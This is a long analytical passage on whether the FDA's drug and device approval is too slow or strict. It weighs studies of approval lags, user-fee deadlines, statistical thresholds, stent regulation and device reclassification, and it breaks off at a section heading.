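FDA officials told Nelson that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, so they reasoned that the missing drugs must have been minor. Peltzman later replied that this count depended on somebody's opinion of which drugs were important, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant fall. Wardell set out to discuss particular drugs in detail, which neither side was doing.

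Wardell and Lasagna compared new drugs in Britain and the United States in nine areas of medicine from 1962 to 1971. By the end of that period, 82 had gone on sale in both countries. Of these, 43 went on sale first in Britain, by an average of 2.8 years, and 25 went on sale first in the United States, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 went on sale in both countries in the same year. Another 98 drugs were on sale in only one of the countries, 77 of them in Britain.

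The timing suggests that the 1962 law caused the lag. Between 1962 and 1965, before the law had its full effect, drugs sold in both countries reached the United States an average of six months before Britain, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Between 1966 and 1971, they reached Britain 15 months before the United States. The lag continued into the 1980s. Of the 204 new drugs introduced in the United States between 1977 and 1987, 114 were already on sale in Britain, and had been for more than five years on average.

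Having more drugs is not necessarily better, so Wardell and Lasagna also reviewed the medical evidence for many of them. Several seem to have been worth having. The United States was the 51st country to get rifampin, one of the least toxic of the highly effective tuberculosis drugs, when the disease was still killing about 6,000 Americans a year. The country was the 56th to get cromolyn, a new kind of asthma drug.

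Their own estimate of the death toll is less convincing. They estimated that sleeping pills and sedatives had caused at least 3,700 accidental deaths in the United States over five years when a much safer sleeping pill was already approved in Britain. In New Zealand, where officials had recommended the safer pill, it accounted for a third of prescriptions for sleep. They inferred that earlier American approval could have prevented a third of the deaths, or about 1,200. That assumes the patients who switched would have been as likely to poison themselves as those who didn't. The example is also awkward because thalidomide's makers had advertised it as a safe alternative to older sedatives.

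They found few offsetting cases in which Americans had been spared a drug that harmed British patients. Two drugs that Britain withdrew had added very little to the total harm from medicines. They concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained by being more cautious than Britain. Their list of withdrawn or restricted drugs omitted practolol. Including it would have made Britain's record look worse, though perhaps not enough to change the conclusion.

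One senior FDA official told Seidman that an economic analysis like Peltzman's was "kind of ridiculous", but called Wardell's work important. In September 1974 Richard Crout, who ran the agency's drug bureau, appeared beside Wardell at a Senate hearing and withdrew the FDA's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing. Wardell told the senators that the agency had improved markedly in the previous two and a half years. By then Britain's lead in antibacterial drugs had disappeared, though it remained in several other areas.

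### Gieringer's balance sheet

Gieringer tried to count both the losses and the gains from slow approval in lives rather than dollars. To estimate the losses, he started with the fall in deaths between 1950 and 1977 from diseases such as stroke, high blood pressure and pneumonia. After talking to medical experts, he credited new drugs with preventing 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people by the end of the period, or 100,000 to 204,000 a year in a population of about 200 million. If every drug had arrived a year later, patients would have lost one year of those benefits over the 27 years, or 37,000 to 76,000 lives a decade.

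The FDA was then taking between 8 and 19 months to approve important drugs. After adjusting for this, he estimated the toll at 21,000 to 120,000 lives a decade. The low end leaves out tuberculosis drugs, because the main advance came before 1950, and the high end includes them.

To estimate the lives saved by slow approval, Gieringer listed the world's drug disasters from 1950 to 1980. Three were far larger than the rest. If thalidomide had gone on sale in the United States, it might have harmed another 10,000 to 19,000 children. An unusually concentrated asthma inhaler killed about 3,500 young people in Britain and elsewhere, and might have killed 8,000 in the United States. Clioquinol, a drug for diarrhea, left thousands of Japanese patients disabled, some of them blind. He thought each of the three could have caused as many as 10,000 American casualties. That makes roughly 30,000 over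 three decades, or 10,000 a decade, which is less than half his lowest estimate of the lives lost to delay.

He also argues that the FDA deserves credit for only one of the three. Nobody had applied to sell the concentrated inhaler in the United States, and American doctors could already prescribe clioquinol.

The comparison has a serious flaw, which Gieringer partly acknowledges. Most of the drugs behind the fall in deaths went on sale before 1962, while the FDA's reviews were still short. The 21,000 to 120,000 is therefore an estimate of how many people would have died if the FDA had delayed those drugs as long as it delayed later ones, not a count of people who died because of the agency. His figures for lives saved are also incomplete, because a list of disasters leaves out harmful drugs that companies abandoned during testing they did only because of the FDA.

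### Generics and COVID-19 vaccines

Mulligan, also a Chicago economist, looked for cases that would avoid the old argument about whether the missing drugs worked. One case was generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. The FDA has already judged the original effective and doctors have years of experience with it, so keeping a generic off the market does little to protect patients from useless treatment, but it does keep prices up. The FDA found that a generic cost 6% less than the branded drug when it was the only generic on sale, 48% less when there were two and 56% less when there were three.

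Cheaper generics also reduce the reward for inventing drugs. In Mulligan's model, the first generic does slightly more harm than good for this reason, but the second and third bring clear gains. He estimates that the growth in generics between 2012 and 2020 was worth about 1% of the original drugs' annual earnings under patent. That is smaller than Peltzman's figure for the 1962 amendments, and Mulligan assumes that easier approval explains all of the growth.

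His other case was the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020 and had made a first batch for trials by 7 February. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Mulligan estimated the cost of a further six-month delay. COVID-19 was killing about 500,000 Americans a year, and he took the vaccine to be 90% effective at preventing death, so the delay would mean 225,000 more deaths. He valued each at $2.1 million, well below the usual $10 million or so, because most of the people dying were old or already ill. This put the cost of the delay at about $470 billion.

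A second method also included what people lose when they stay at home, close schools and put off seeing a doctor because they have no vaccine. Its estimates ranged from $0.7 trillion to $2 trillion, depending mainly on how much a vaccine would revive the economy. Most of that range comes from lost activity rather than deaths. Mulligan argues that delay can defeat the purpose of regulation because people turn to substitutes, such as closing schools, that nobody has to prove safe or effective.

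These figures estimate the effects of a hypothetical delay and don't show that the FDA caused one. Trials and building up production took most of the eleven months between design and authorisation. Mulligan assumes that delaying approval by a month delays manufacturing and every other step by a month. That is a poor description of 2020, when the government paid companies to produce doses before the FDA had decided. Only about 14 million doses were ready by the end of December, so authorising the vaccines in, say, September would have protected far fewer people at first than his figures imply.

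### Was fear of blame the cause?

Peltzman's and Wardell's comparisons measure the combined effect of a stricter law, cautious officials and slow administration, and none of the estimates isolates fear of blame. Congress decided in 1962 that companies had to prove effectiveness, so even an official with no fear of blame would have had to wait for the trials. The reason for the beta-blocker delay is also unclear, because two different motives would have led to the same animal studies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute thinks officials feared what Congress and the newspapers would do if the drugs turned out to cause tumors, while Kennedy said he was worried about the tumors themselves.

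Inefficiency also slowed drug approval. According to Wardell's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, Congress's auditors blamed bureaucratic holdups and poor communication for excessive delays in their preliminary findings in 1979. Most of the eleven earlier public inquiries had reached similar conclusions.

The generics in Mulligan's study are the best evidence that a drug regulator can be very slow even when it has little reason to fear a disaster. A copy of a familiar medicine is very unlikely to cause harm on the scale of thalidomide. The law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on each application, but the median approval in 2015 took 42 months. The agency had said it needed money for more reviewers, and Congress had let it charge companies fees from 2012, but the median had risen by ten months since then. Approvals increased only after Scott Gottlieb, a longstanding critic of the FDA's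 slowness, became commissioner in May 2017 and gave priority to drugs with little competition. They rose from 54 a month in the two years before he arrived to 73 a month during his tenure, then fell to 61 after he left.

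## What happened when drug review was made faster?

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies that apply to sell new drugs, twenty years before Congress let it charge the makers of generics. The agency spends the fees on reviewers and in return promises to answer applications within a set time. Because companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective but got an answer months sooner, the act is the best available test of whether the agency had been too slow.

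### Fees in return for deadlines

Philipson and Sun (2007) describe the review deadlines in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*. The FDA had to finish reviewing 90% of "priority" applications within six months. An application could qualify as priority if the drug was novel or if patients had no good alternative. For other drugs, the limit was 12 months at first and later ten. The FDA can meet a deadline by either approving the drug or sending a letter turning it down.

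In 2007 dollars, the fee for a full application rose from about $141,000 in 1993 to $618,000 in 2004. Fees came to pay for 40% to 50% of the agency's new drug reviews, according to *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2019).

Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the fall, or nearly seven months per drug, to the original act and its first renewal. Most of the improvement came before 1997.

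Seven months is a long time for a dying patient, but it is a small part of the time it takes to develop a drug. Philipson and Sun put human trials and FDA review together at 6.6 to 13 years, most of it spent on trials. The act therefore tests whether the FDA was taking too long to review the evidence, but not whether it was requiring too much.

### Americans go first

Americans once waited years for drugs already on sale in Britain, but by the 2000s they usually got new drugs before Europeans and Canadians. Nicholas Downing, then a Yale medical student, and his colleagues compared how long the FDA, the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada took to review novel drugs between 2001 and 2010. The review times below come from BioCentury's *Study shows FDA faster at reviews than EMA, Health Canada*, and the first-round approval rates come from RAPS (2012), the news service of a society for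 regulatory professionals.

| | FDA | European Medicines Agency | Health Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median first review | 303 days | 366 days | 352 days |
| Median total review | 322 days | 366 days | 393 days |
| Approved in the first round | 62% | 96% | 69% |

The FDA's lead in review speed was larger, at more than three months, among drugs that all three regulators had approved (Medical Xpress, 2012). This suggests that the FDA was not faster only because it received different drugs. It also sent more drugs back for another round of review, which should have made it look slower.

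Downing's medians don't show how long the FDA's slowest reviews took. The agency approved the cancer drug Gleevec in under 80 days, but some of its reviews lasted nearly four years, longer than any by the other two regulators.

Of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, 64% were approved first in the United States. For drugs approved in both the United States and Canada, the share was 86%. These percentages overstate the FDA's speed, because a company may apply first in the country where it expects to earn most. *The Case for Mutual Recognition of Drug Approvals*, from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, found that 149 drugs were approved in the United States a median of 350 days before Canada. Yet Downing's median review times for the two countries differ by only 71 days. The samples aren't the same, but most of Canada's delay was probably time spent waiting for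 companies to apply.

No newer comparison on the same scale has replaced Downing's, but outside experts told Newsday that the FDA's current reviews, which take six to ten months, are still among the world's fastest.

When the FDA approves a drug before any other regulator, doctors discover its rare side effects in American patients. With thalidomide, by contrast, Americans escaped most of the harm because Europeans had taken it first.

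### Life-years gained and lost

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) made the most ambitious attempt to weigh the benefit of faster review against the harm. They used drug sales to estimate how much each drug was worth to patients and to its manufacturer, then calculated what both gained from its earlier approval. For example, if a drug is worth $600 million a year to patients, getting it seven months earlier is worth roughly $350 million.

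Philipson and colleagues estimate that faster review gained patients $7 billion to $20 billion, depending on companies' power to set prices while a drug is under patent. Companies gained another $7 billion to $11 billion by the same estimate. The researchers say the total, $14 billion to $31 billion, is equivalent to saving 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

To estimate the harm, they took the drugs that companies submitted under the first two versions of the act and later withdrew for safety reasons. They assumed that the act caused every withdrawal and that nobody benefited from any of the drugs. Even then, the loss came to about 56,000 life-years, which they call an extreme upper bound.

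The gain is a sum of money converted into life-years, not a count of lives. Dividing the dollars by the life-years gives $100,000 per life-year at both ends of the range. The total also includes company profits. Counting only the gain to patients, at the same rate, leaves 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. That is still more than 56,000, but not by much at the low end.

The net benefit of faster review can disappear if a year of life is valued more highly. In their summary of the same research, Philipson and Sun put the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, or between $100,000 and about $300,000 for each of the 56,000 life-years. At the higher value, the worst-case safety cost is more than twice the lowest estimate of what patients gained.

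The upper bound may also be too low. David Graham's lower estimate is that Vioxx, one of the withdrawn drugs, caused 88,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. If a quarter of those were fatal and each death cost five years of life, patients lost 110,000 life-years to Vioxx alone. But Merck withdrew Vioxx because of a trial that reported about five years after approval, so a few more months of review would probably not have saved those patients. Philipson and colleagues may have underestimated the harm from withdrawn drugs, but they greatly overstated the share caused by faster review.

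The method also shares a weakness with Peltzman's study of the 1962 amendments, because it treats sales as a measure of a drug's value.

Faster review also makes a drug more profitable, so companies may develop more drugs, a benefit that Philipson and colleagues left out. Chorniy and colleagues compared FDA review times for drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 with the number of drugs in development for the same diseases in 2006. For diseases where reviews had taken three months longer, companies had on average one fewer drug in development. Some diseases are harder to treat, which could explain both the slower reviews and the smaller number of drugs in development. Chorniy and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting the pages in each drug's application, a rough measure of how complicated it was.

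### Just before the deadline

Deadlines could do harm even if faster review is good on average. *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2007) adds a bonus for approving a drug on time to Carpenter's earlier model of an agency that waits for evidence. Suppose the agency would normally approve a drug once it expected no more than eight injuries a year, but would accept nine to get the bonus. It would approve a drug with an estimate of 8.6 the week before the deadline, but a week later, with the bonus gone, it would wait for better data on the same drug.

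In the model, approvals therefore bunch up just before the deadline and nearly stop just after it. The agency decides sooner but makes more mistakes. Rare dangers are a particular problem because reviewers can learn about a drug's effect on blood pressure from every patient, but about liver failure only from the few who develop it.

Two features of the model fit the FDA badly. It gives a bonus only for approvals, whereas under the actual law a refusal also meets the deadline. It also assumes that longer reviews produce more data, but most of the patient data arrive before the review starts, so extra months give reviewers more time to study the results but seldom much new data. The bonus is more realistic if investors and patient groups press harder for approval as the deadline approaches, as Carpenter has argued they do.

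In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied actual approvals and found that decisions were concentrated in the weeks before the deadline, and that drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the result and pointed to errors in the data, which Carpenter's team corrected. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found more withdrawals and serious safety warnings among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suspected that deadlines cut short late-stage discussions with outside advisers.

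It is hard to know how much of this the deadline caused. Reviewers can finish the easy applications early, so the drugs left near the end may be riskier ones that would have had more problems anyway. The fairest comparison would be with drugs approved just after the deadline, which were also difficult to review, but if the model is right, there are very few of them.

In papers published in 2002, 2004 and 2008, the economist Mary Olson found that doctors and patients reported more adverse reactions to drugs that the FDA had reviewed faster. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang looked for the same link in 2006 and did not find it. Chorniy and colleagues, who summarise this research, also cite three studies of drug withdrawals, none of which found that the user fee act was to blame.

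The withdrawal studies are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because withdrawals are rare. Of the drugs that the FDA approved between 1979 and 2002, 2.5% were later withdrawn, or about five in every 200. If faster review had doubled the risk, the next 200 drugs would have produced about ten withdrawals, and a difference of five could easily be chance. Reports of adverse reactions are far more numerous, so they can reveal smaller effects. But the FDA gives its fastest reviews to drugs for serious diseases, and very sick patients have more medical crises for doctors to report, so these drugs could draw more reports even if faster review did not make them less safe.

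Deadlines probably did some harm, and nobody has measured it well. But the harm would have to total about 70,000 lost life-years to cancel out even the lowest estimate of what patients gained from faster review. That is possible only if drugs that stayed on the market did much of the damage, or if several more months of review would have caught a drug like Vioxx.

### More staff or less fear?

If speeding up review was worthwhile, the FDA had been taking too long before 1992. A shortage of staff could have caused the same delay as fear of blame, so critics can't conclude from the delay alone that officials were afraid.

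Suppose an application spends 18 months waiting for a reviewer and six months under review. If hiring more reviewers cuts the wait by a year, patients get the drug a year earlier, even if reviewers fear another thalidomide as much as before and demand just as much certainty. In the earlier model, the delay shrinks while the decision threshold stays the same.

Chorniy and colleagues cite Olson's finding that a substantial portion of the reduction in review times came from the extra resources. If fear of blame had been the main obstacle, money for reviewers shouldn't have helped so much.

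But the act also changed what officials could be blamed for. Before 1992 nobody outside the agency could easily say that a review was late. Afterwards every application had a due date, and the companies paying for the reviews could count how often the FDA missed one. Congress has to renew the act every few years, which gives critics a regular occasion to complain. So some of the speed may have come from officials' new fear of being blamed for delay.

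Congress introduced deadlines and extra staff together, for the whole agency, so researchers can't separate the two explanations by comparing reviewers who got only deadlines with reviewers who got only extra colleagues. The generic drug fees of 2012 do show that extra funding doesn't always produce results quickly.

### Reviews in one or two months

Cutting reviews from 24 months to 14 may have been worthwhile, but it doesn't follow that cutting them to two would be better still. In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a scheme for faster review of selected drugs. A company with a voucher could expect an answer in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. To qualify, its drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, such as responding to a public health crisis, moving manufacturing to the United States or making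 medicines more affordable.

A company with a voucher also had more contact with FDA staff, who could start reviewing parts of the application before the company had submitted the rest. Reviewers made a recommendation, and a council that included senior leaders then discussed it. The FDA said its standards for safety and effectiveness would stay the same.

Some officials had doubts from the start. Newsday reported that it was unclear inside the agency who had the legal authority to approve a drug under the scheme, and that managers told staff working on an obesity pill they could skip certain steps to meet the deadline. According to RAPS's *DIA*, Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". In Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026), Richard Pazdur, who briefly headed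 the drug center in 2025, called speed a "sophomoric" goal and said the aim should be efficiency.

Other critics complained that the selection of drugs was opaque and controlled by political appointees, according to Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026). Some suspected that the administration was rewarding companies that had agreed to President Trump's demands for lower prices. Kuntz's *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (2026) reports that Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, objected that political appointees had too much say over the reviews themselves. Officially, the FDA's drug and vaccine centers kept the final decision.

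Reuters found that several of the scheme's early reviews were running late. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, saw this as a good sign because it suggested that reviewers were still willing to say they weren't sure.

By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. They included the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss. But it had awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, relays a Reuters report that the agency has shelved the scheme. One source said companies can keep their applications open, but the applications will not advance. The health department denies this and says the pilot is continuing while the FDA considers comments from a public hearing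 in June. Career scientists are again setting the pace of review for the nine drugs still in the scheme.

The 12 approvals show little about whether the FDA could safely review every drug in two months. Officials picked the drugs, perhaps partly because the evidence for them was already strong, and most side effects that trials miss would not have appeared yet. Fernandez Lynch called the scheme "the worst of both worlds", because it risked political influence over drugs that might have qualified for other fast routes anyway. One of the latest approvals, the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, supports her point about other fast routes. Makary's council never vetted it, and the FDA approved it about as quickly as it usually approves breakthrough cancer drugs.

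## How much caution would be right?

After 1992 the FDA reviewed evidence faster, but it required just as much. A critic who calls that requirement over-cautious needs some idea of how much evidence would be right. Montazerhodjat and Lo, researchers at MIT, tried to calculate this for individual diseases in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015). They compared the usual statistical standard for drug trials with the standard that would do patients the least harm.

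### What the 2.5% threshold means

In a typical trial, half the patients get the new drug and half get a placebo or the existing treatment. Even if the drug does nothing, the first group may do better by luck. Statisticians therefore calculate the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a drug passes only if that probability is below 2.5%, so about 25 of every 1,000 useless drugs would pass. Companies usually recruit enough patients to give a drug that works about an 80% chance of passing.

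A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, but the share of passing drugs that are useless also depends on how many of the drugs in trials work. That share is about 3% if half of them work and 22% if only one in ten does.

Montazerhodjat and Lo say these conventions came to medicine from other industries, mainly manufacturing. A factory that throws away a sound product loses much less than a dying patient who can't get a drug that works.

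### Pricing the two errors

To put a price on each error, they first measured how bad each disease was:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

A year lived with a disability counts as a fraction of a year lost. The fraction is 0.005 for mild anemia and 0.519 for terminal cancer without medication. If 30 of 100 people with a disease die during the year, and the other 70 live with a disability that counts as 0.4, the severity of the disease is (30 + 70 × 0.4)/100, or 0.58. In US data for 2010, severity was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

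They set the harm per patient of refusing a drug that works equal to the severity of the disease. For the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects, they used 0.07 for every disease, which they got by applying the same severity formula to Americans harmed by medical treatment. By these measures, a wrongful refusal is about ten times as bad as a wrongful approval for pancreatic cancer, but slightly less bad for prostate cancer.

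In the model, a drug entering the trial has a 50% chance of working. A larger trial makes both errors rarer, but it gives more people a drug that may not work and delays its approval if it does. Each extra patient per group adds a loss equal to 0.004% of the loss from never having the drug, so 1,000 patients per group add 4%. The best design is the combination of trial size and threshold with the lowest expected loss.

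The table's threshold ranges for pancreatic and prostate cancer come from the published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019). The other thresholds and all the severities and trial sizes come from the 2015 working paper, which put the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at 27.9%. The last column is the decision threshold *B*/(*B* + *H*) that the paper's prices imply.

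| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best significance threshold | Refuse if the chance that the drug is useless exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 23.9–27.8% | 91% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 88% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% | 72% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% | 59% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 42% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2–1.5% | 42% |

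With these weights, the FDA should approve a drug for pancreatic cancer even if it is 90% likely to be useless. That is hard to believe. The result follows from counting the full severity of the disease as the harm from wrongly refusing a drug, as though every effective drug were a cure. Yet in the model, effective drugs improve patients' results by only an eighth of a standard deviation. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, refusing it would do about 0.07 of harm, the same as approving a useless one. For a viral pneumonia with a severity of 0.07 and a similarly small number of patients, the working paper gives a best threshold of 4.5%, which is still looser than 2.5% but far stricter than 24%.

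The best threshold also depends heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. Raising that chance from 50% to 60% raises the best threshold for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%. I would trust the model to rank diseases, but not to set the threshold for any one of them.

### One threshold for every disease

In the working paper, the best threshold was above 2.5% for 20 of 25 deadly diseases and below it for the other five: diabetes, chronic kidney disease, chronic lung disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo conclude that a single threshold is too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lax for the mildest.

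Using a single number for every disease looks more like habit than a uniform fear of blame, which doesn't predict this pattern. Officials who dreaded another thalidomide whatever the drug was for would be too strict about all diseases. They would still ask for less proof for pancreatic cancer than for diabetes, because even an official who gives lost benefits only a fifth of their full weight would give them more weight when the disease is deadlier. Fear may help to keep the habit going, since an official who accepts weaker evidence than usual has to defend the exception if the drug turns out badly.

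The evidence that the threshold is sometimes too lax is weaker than the evidence that it is sometimes too strict. The low thresholds calculated for common diseases assume very large trials, where a strict threshold can be used without missing many good drugs. The working paper also describes a conventional trial with 1,150 patients per group. At that size, its formula gives a best threshold of about 5% for prostate cancer, so 2.5% would be too strict for that disease too.

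The FDA also applies its threshold less rigidly in practice. It approved the Duchenne drug eteplirsen based on a main trial with only 12 patients, although Montazerhodjat and Lo found no mention of looser statistical standards in the published descriptions of its programmes for serious diseases.

### What heart-failure patients would accept

Patients themselves can also judge how serious each error is. In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between imaginary medical devices. The devices differed in their risks of death and complications, the years of life they added, and how active a patient could be during those years. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much patients would lose if a useless, risky device were approved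 and if a good one were refused.

For a trial with 600 patients per group, the best threshold was 3.2%. It could fall below 2.5% if the device was riskier or the patients were more averse to risk. Although heart failure is a serious disease, the threshold based on its patients' own preferences was close to the conventional one. The FDA and device makers both helped fund the work and had staff on the team. The companies would have gained from a much looser standard, so their involvement is no reason to think that 3.2% is too low.

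The result is for one hypothetical device, but the survey, unlike disease statistics, lets patients give a death caused by treatment whatever extra weight they choose.

### The drugs that strict trials prevent

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, praised the 2015 paper but thought it understated the harm done by strictness. He made two main objections in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article published by FEE, a free-market foundation.

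One objection was that the model treats the supply of drugs as fixed, but larger trials cost companies more, so they develop fewer drugs. Peltzman made the same complaint about the 1962 amendments. Tabarrok adds that even a mistaken approval helps a little, because the drug's sales reward research.

His other objection was that the model ends with the decision, although mistaken approvals tend to be discovered later and mistaken refusals hardly ever are. If he is right, a mistaken approval does less harm than the model assumes, and the best threshold is even looser. He would combine large trials with low thresholds, and would prefer the FDA to publish its opinion of a drug, as a consumer magazine does, rather than ban it.

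His point about supply is good, because the model includes the delay that a larger trial causes patients but not the cost to the company. The point about rewarding research is weaker, because a company that can make money from useless drugs has less reason to look for good ones.

The time it takes to discover a mistake depends on the product, and with Vioxx it was about five years. Refusals are also less final than Tabarrok suggests, since the FDA often turns a drug down at first and approves it after another round of review.

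### Knowledge nobody else would pay for

Defenders of strict approval say that it produces knowledge, because companies would otherwise test too little. A trial costs a company millions of dollars and may produce bad results. Even if the results are good, much of the benefit goes to doctors and patients.

They also say that approval creates trust. A doctor who can't tell good new products from bad ones may avoid them all, so a strict regulator can make the market larger. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues made this argument in 2010.

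Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, quantified both arguments by studying coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open a blocked heart artery. From 2004 to 2013, the period they studied, the FDA required proof that a new stent was safe and effective, which usually meant a large randomised trial. In the European Union, a private certifier chosen by the company checked safety and basic performance. Grennan and Town collected monthly prices and sales from 372 American hospitals and 416 in five European countries.

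| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stents on the market | 11 | 39 |
| Stents with a published trial before sale | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median time in those trials | 28 months | 19 months |

Europeans had more stents to choose from, and they got the ones that later reached the United States an average of ten months before Americans did. But 81% of the European products never reached the United States, and European doctors knew much less about what they were implanting.

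To find out whether the extra knowledge mattered, Grennan and Town compared stents on sale in Europe that were also going through American trials with stents that were not. Doctors seemed about equally unsure of both groups at first. Over time, European hospitals used the stents that were in trials more, and their use became steadier. Neither change happened with the other stents, so doctors were apparently learning from the trials but learning almost nothing from everyday use.

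Grennan and Town then modelled how doctors choose between stents of uncertain quality. They estimate that with no testing, and with prices and products unchanged, only 12.5% of patients examined for blocked arteries would get a stent, compared with the 24% who got one under European testing. This supports the argument about trust, since the untested market would be about half the size.

In the model, the best policy required trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than European rules did, which would have raised the combined gains of patients and companies in Europe by 3% to 7%. The American rules were statistically indistinguishable from this policy, so on this evidence the FDA was not too cautious about stents.

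European doctors also learned from American trials. When Grennan and Town accounted for this, their estimate of the gain from stricter European rules fell by more than half. They estimate that Europe would have lost 6.4% of its gains from stents if the FDA had dropped its extra requirements. So a regulator that seems too strict for its own country may be closer to the right level of strictness for the world as a whole.

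The results depend on how much stents varied in quality, and so on how much there was to learn from trials. If they had varied half as much, longer trials would have brought almost no benefit. Stents are also unusual because a small group of specialists chooses them and follows the research closely. Both regions tested basic safety, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of having no safety tests.

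The study also leaves out any effect of strict rules on early research, so it doesn't test Tabarrok's point about drugs that companies never develop. But it counts against his claim that mistaken approvals get corrected. In Europe, nobody systematically recorded how patients fared with each stent, so doctors learned very little from ordinary use. If such records had been as informative as trials and had cost nothing, Europe would not have needed longer trials, and the gains from stents could have been up to 18% higher. Tabarrok's preferred system could work well if somebody collected this data.

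### When the FDA relaxed its rules

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and cost companies about $75 million on average to get through the process. Class II devices usually need only to be substantially equivalent to an existing device, at a cost of about $24 million. Makers of Class I devices generally just register their factories.

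The agency sometimes moves an established type of device to a lower class. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared these types with similar ones whose class had not changed. Soft contact lenses, for example, moved from Class III to Class II, and ventilator tubing from Class II to Class I.

Moving types of device from Class III to Class II raised patent filings and applications to the FDA by 140% to 315%. Later patents also drew more citations. The number of companies entering the market for the first time rose by 600%, though from a base of only one new company every ten years for each type of device. Grennan and Town left out this large effect on research. The growth also suggests that these markets did not need strict review to keep buyers' trust, probably because doctors already knew the products.

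The effect on safety is less certain. Rogers found no consistent, statistically significant change in serious injuries after device types moved from Class III to Class II, but his preferred estimate suggests hospitalisations may have risen. The FDA moved only 12 device types this way on its own initiative, so the study could easily have missed a real increase.

Devices that moved from Class II to Class I seem to have become safer. Reported hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%, and procedures using the devices became 32% cheaper. Rogers thinks lawsuits explain the improvement in safety. Companies could often cite FDA review as a defence in court, and they lost that defence when the review requirement ended. Safety improved mostly among devices from large companies, which can't escape damages by going bankrupt as easily as small ones. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015,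 their makers had no such defence to lose, and safety did not detectably change.

The FDA chose devices it already considered lower-risk for their class, so the results don't show what would happen if it relaxed its rules for new or dangerous ones. Rogers found that safety tended to improve more for device types that had been on the market longer. The estimated effect changed from harmful to helpful at about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II, and at about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. More than 80% of the device types still in Class III are over 30 years old. The 30-year figure comes from a small sample, but it suggests that the FDA keeps strict rules on some familiar products for too long.

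This fits the evidence on stents, where testing was valuable because doctors were unsure how good each new product was. After decades of use, there is much less to learn, and the same rules mostly keep competitors out.

Fear of blame may not be the main reason the FDA is slow to relax its rules. Contact lenses took nearly ten years to reach Class II, and Rogers says this was largely because the agency relied on data that belonged to manufacturers.

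### The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials

In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine what researchers already knew with the trial's results. The agency had promised the drug industry such guidance in the 2022 user-fee agreement, according to the magazine Undark.

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that a drug works, which a significance test doesn't. An official needs that probability to weigh the two errors openly, and also has to say how bad each error would be, as Montazerhodjat and Lo did. The draft is therefore a fairly cautious step towards explicit trade-offs.

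The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues reviewed the FDA's draft for a medical journal. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (Gelman, 2026) explains that the draft keeps the usual limit on the chance of passing a useless drug when researchers bring little earlier information to the analysis, but no longer insists on it when they bring a lot. Gelman's team agrees with relaxing the requirement in that case, because the limit is calculated as if the drug had no effect, and the earlier evidence may suggest that it has one.

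Another group of experienced trial statisticians is warier, fearing that companies will choose favourable starting assumptions and that results will rest on claims nobody can check. Gelman accepts that a bad assumption can produce a bad answer, but points out that companies already make many other choices in designing and analysing their trials. He wants them to justify the earlier information they use and to report results with and without it.

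## Do other approval and warning bodies err in the same direction?

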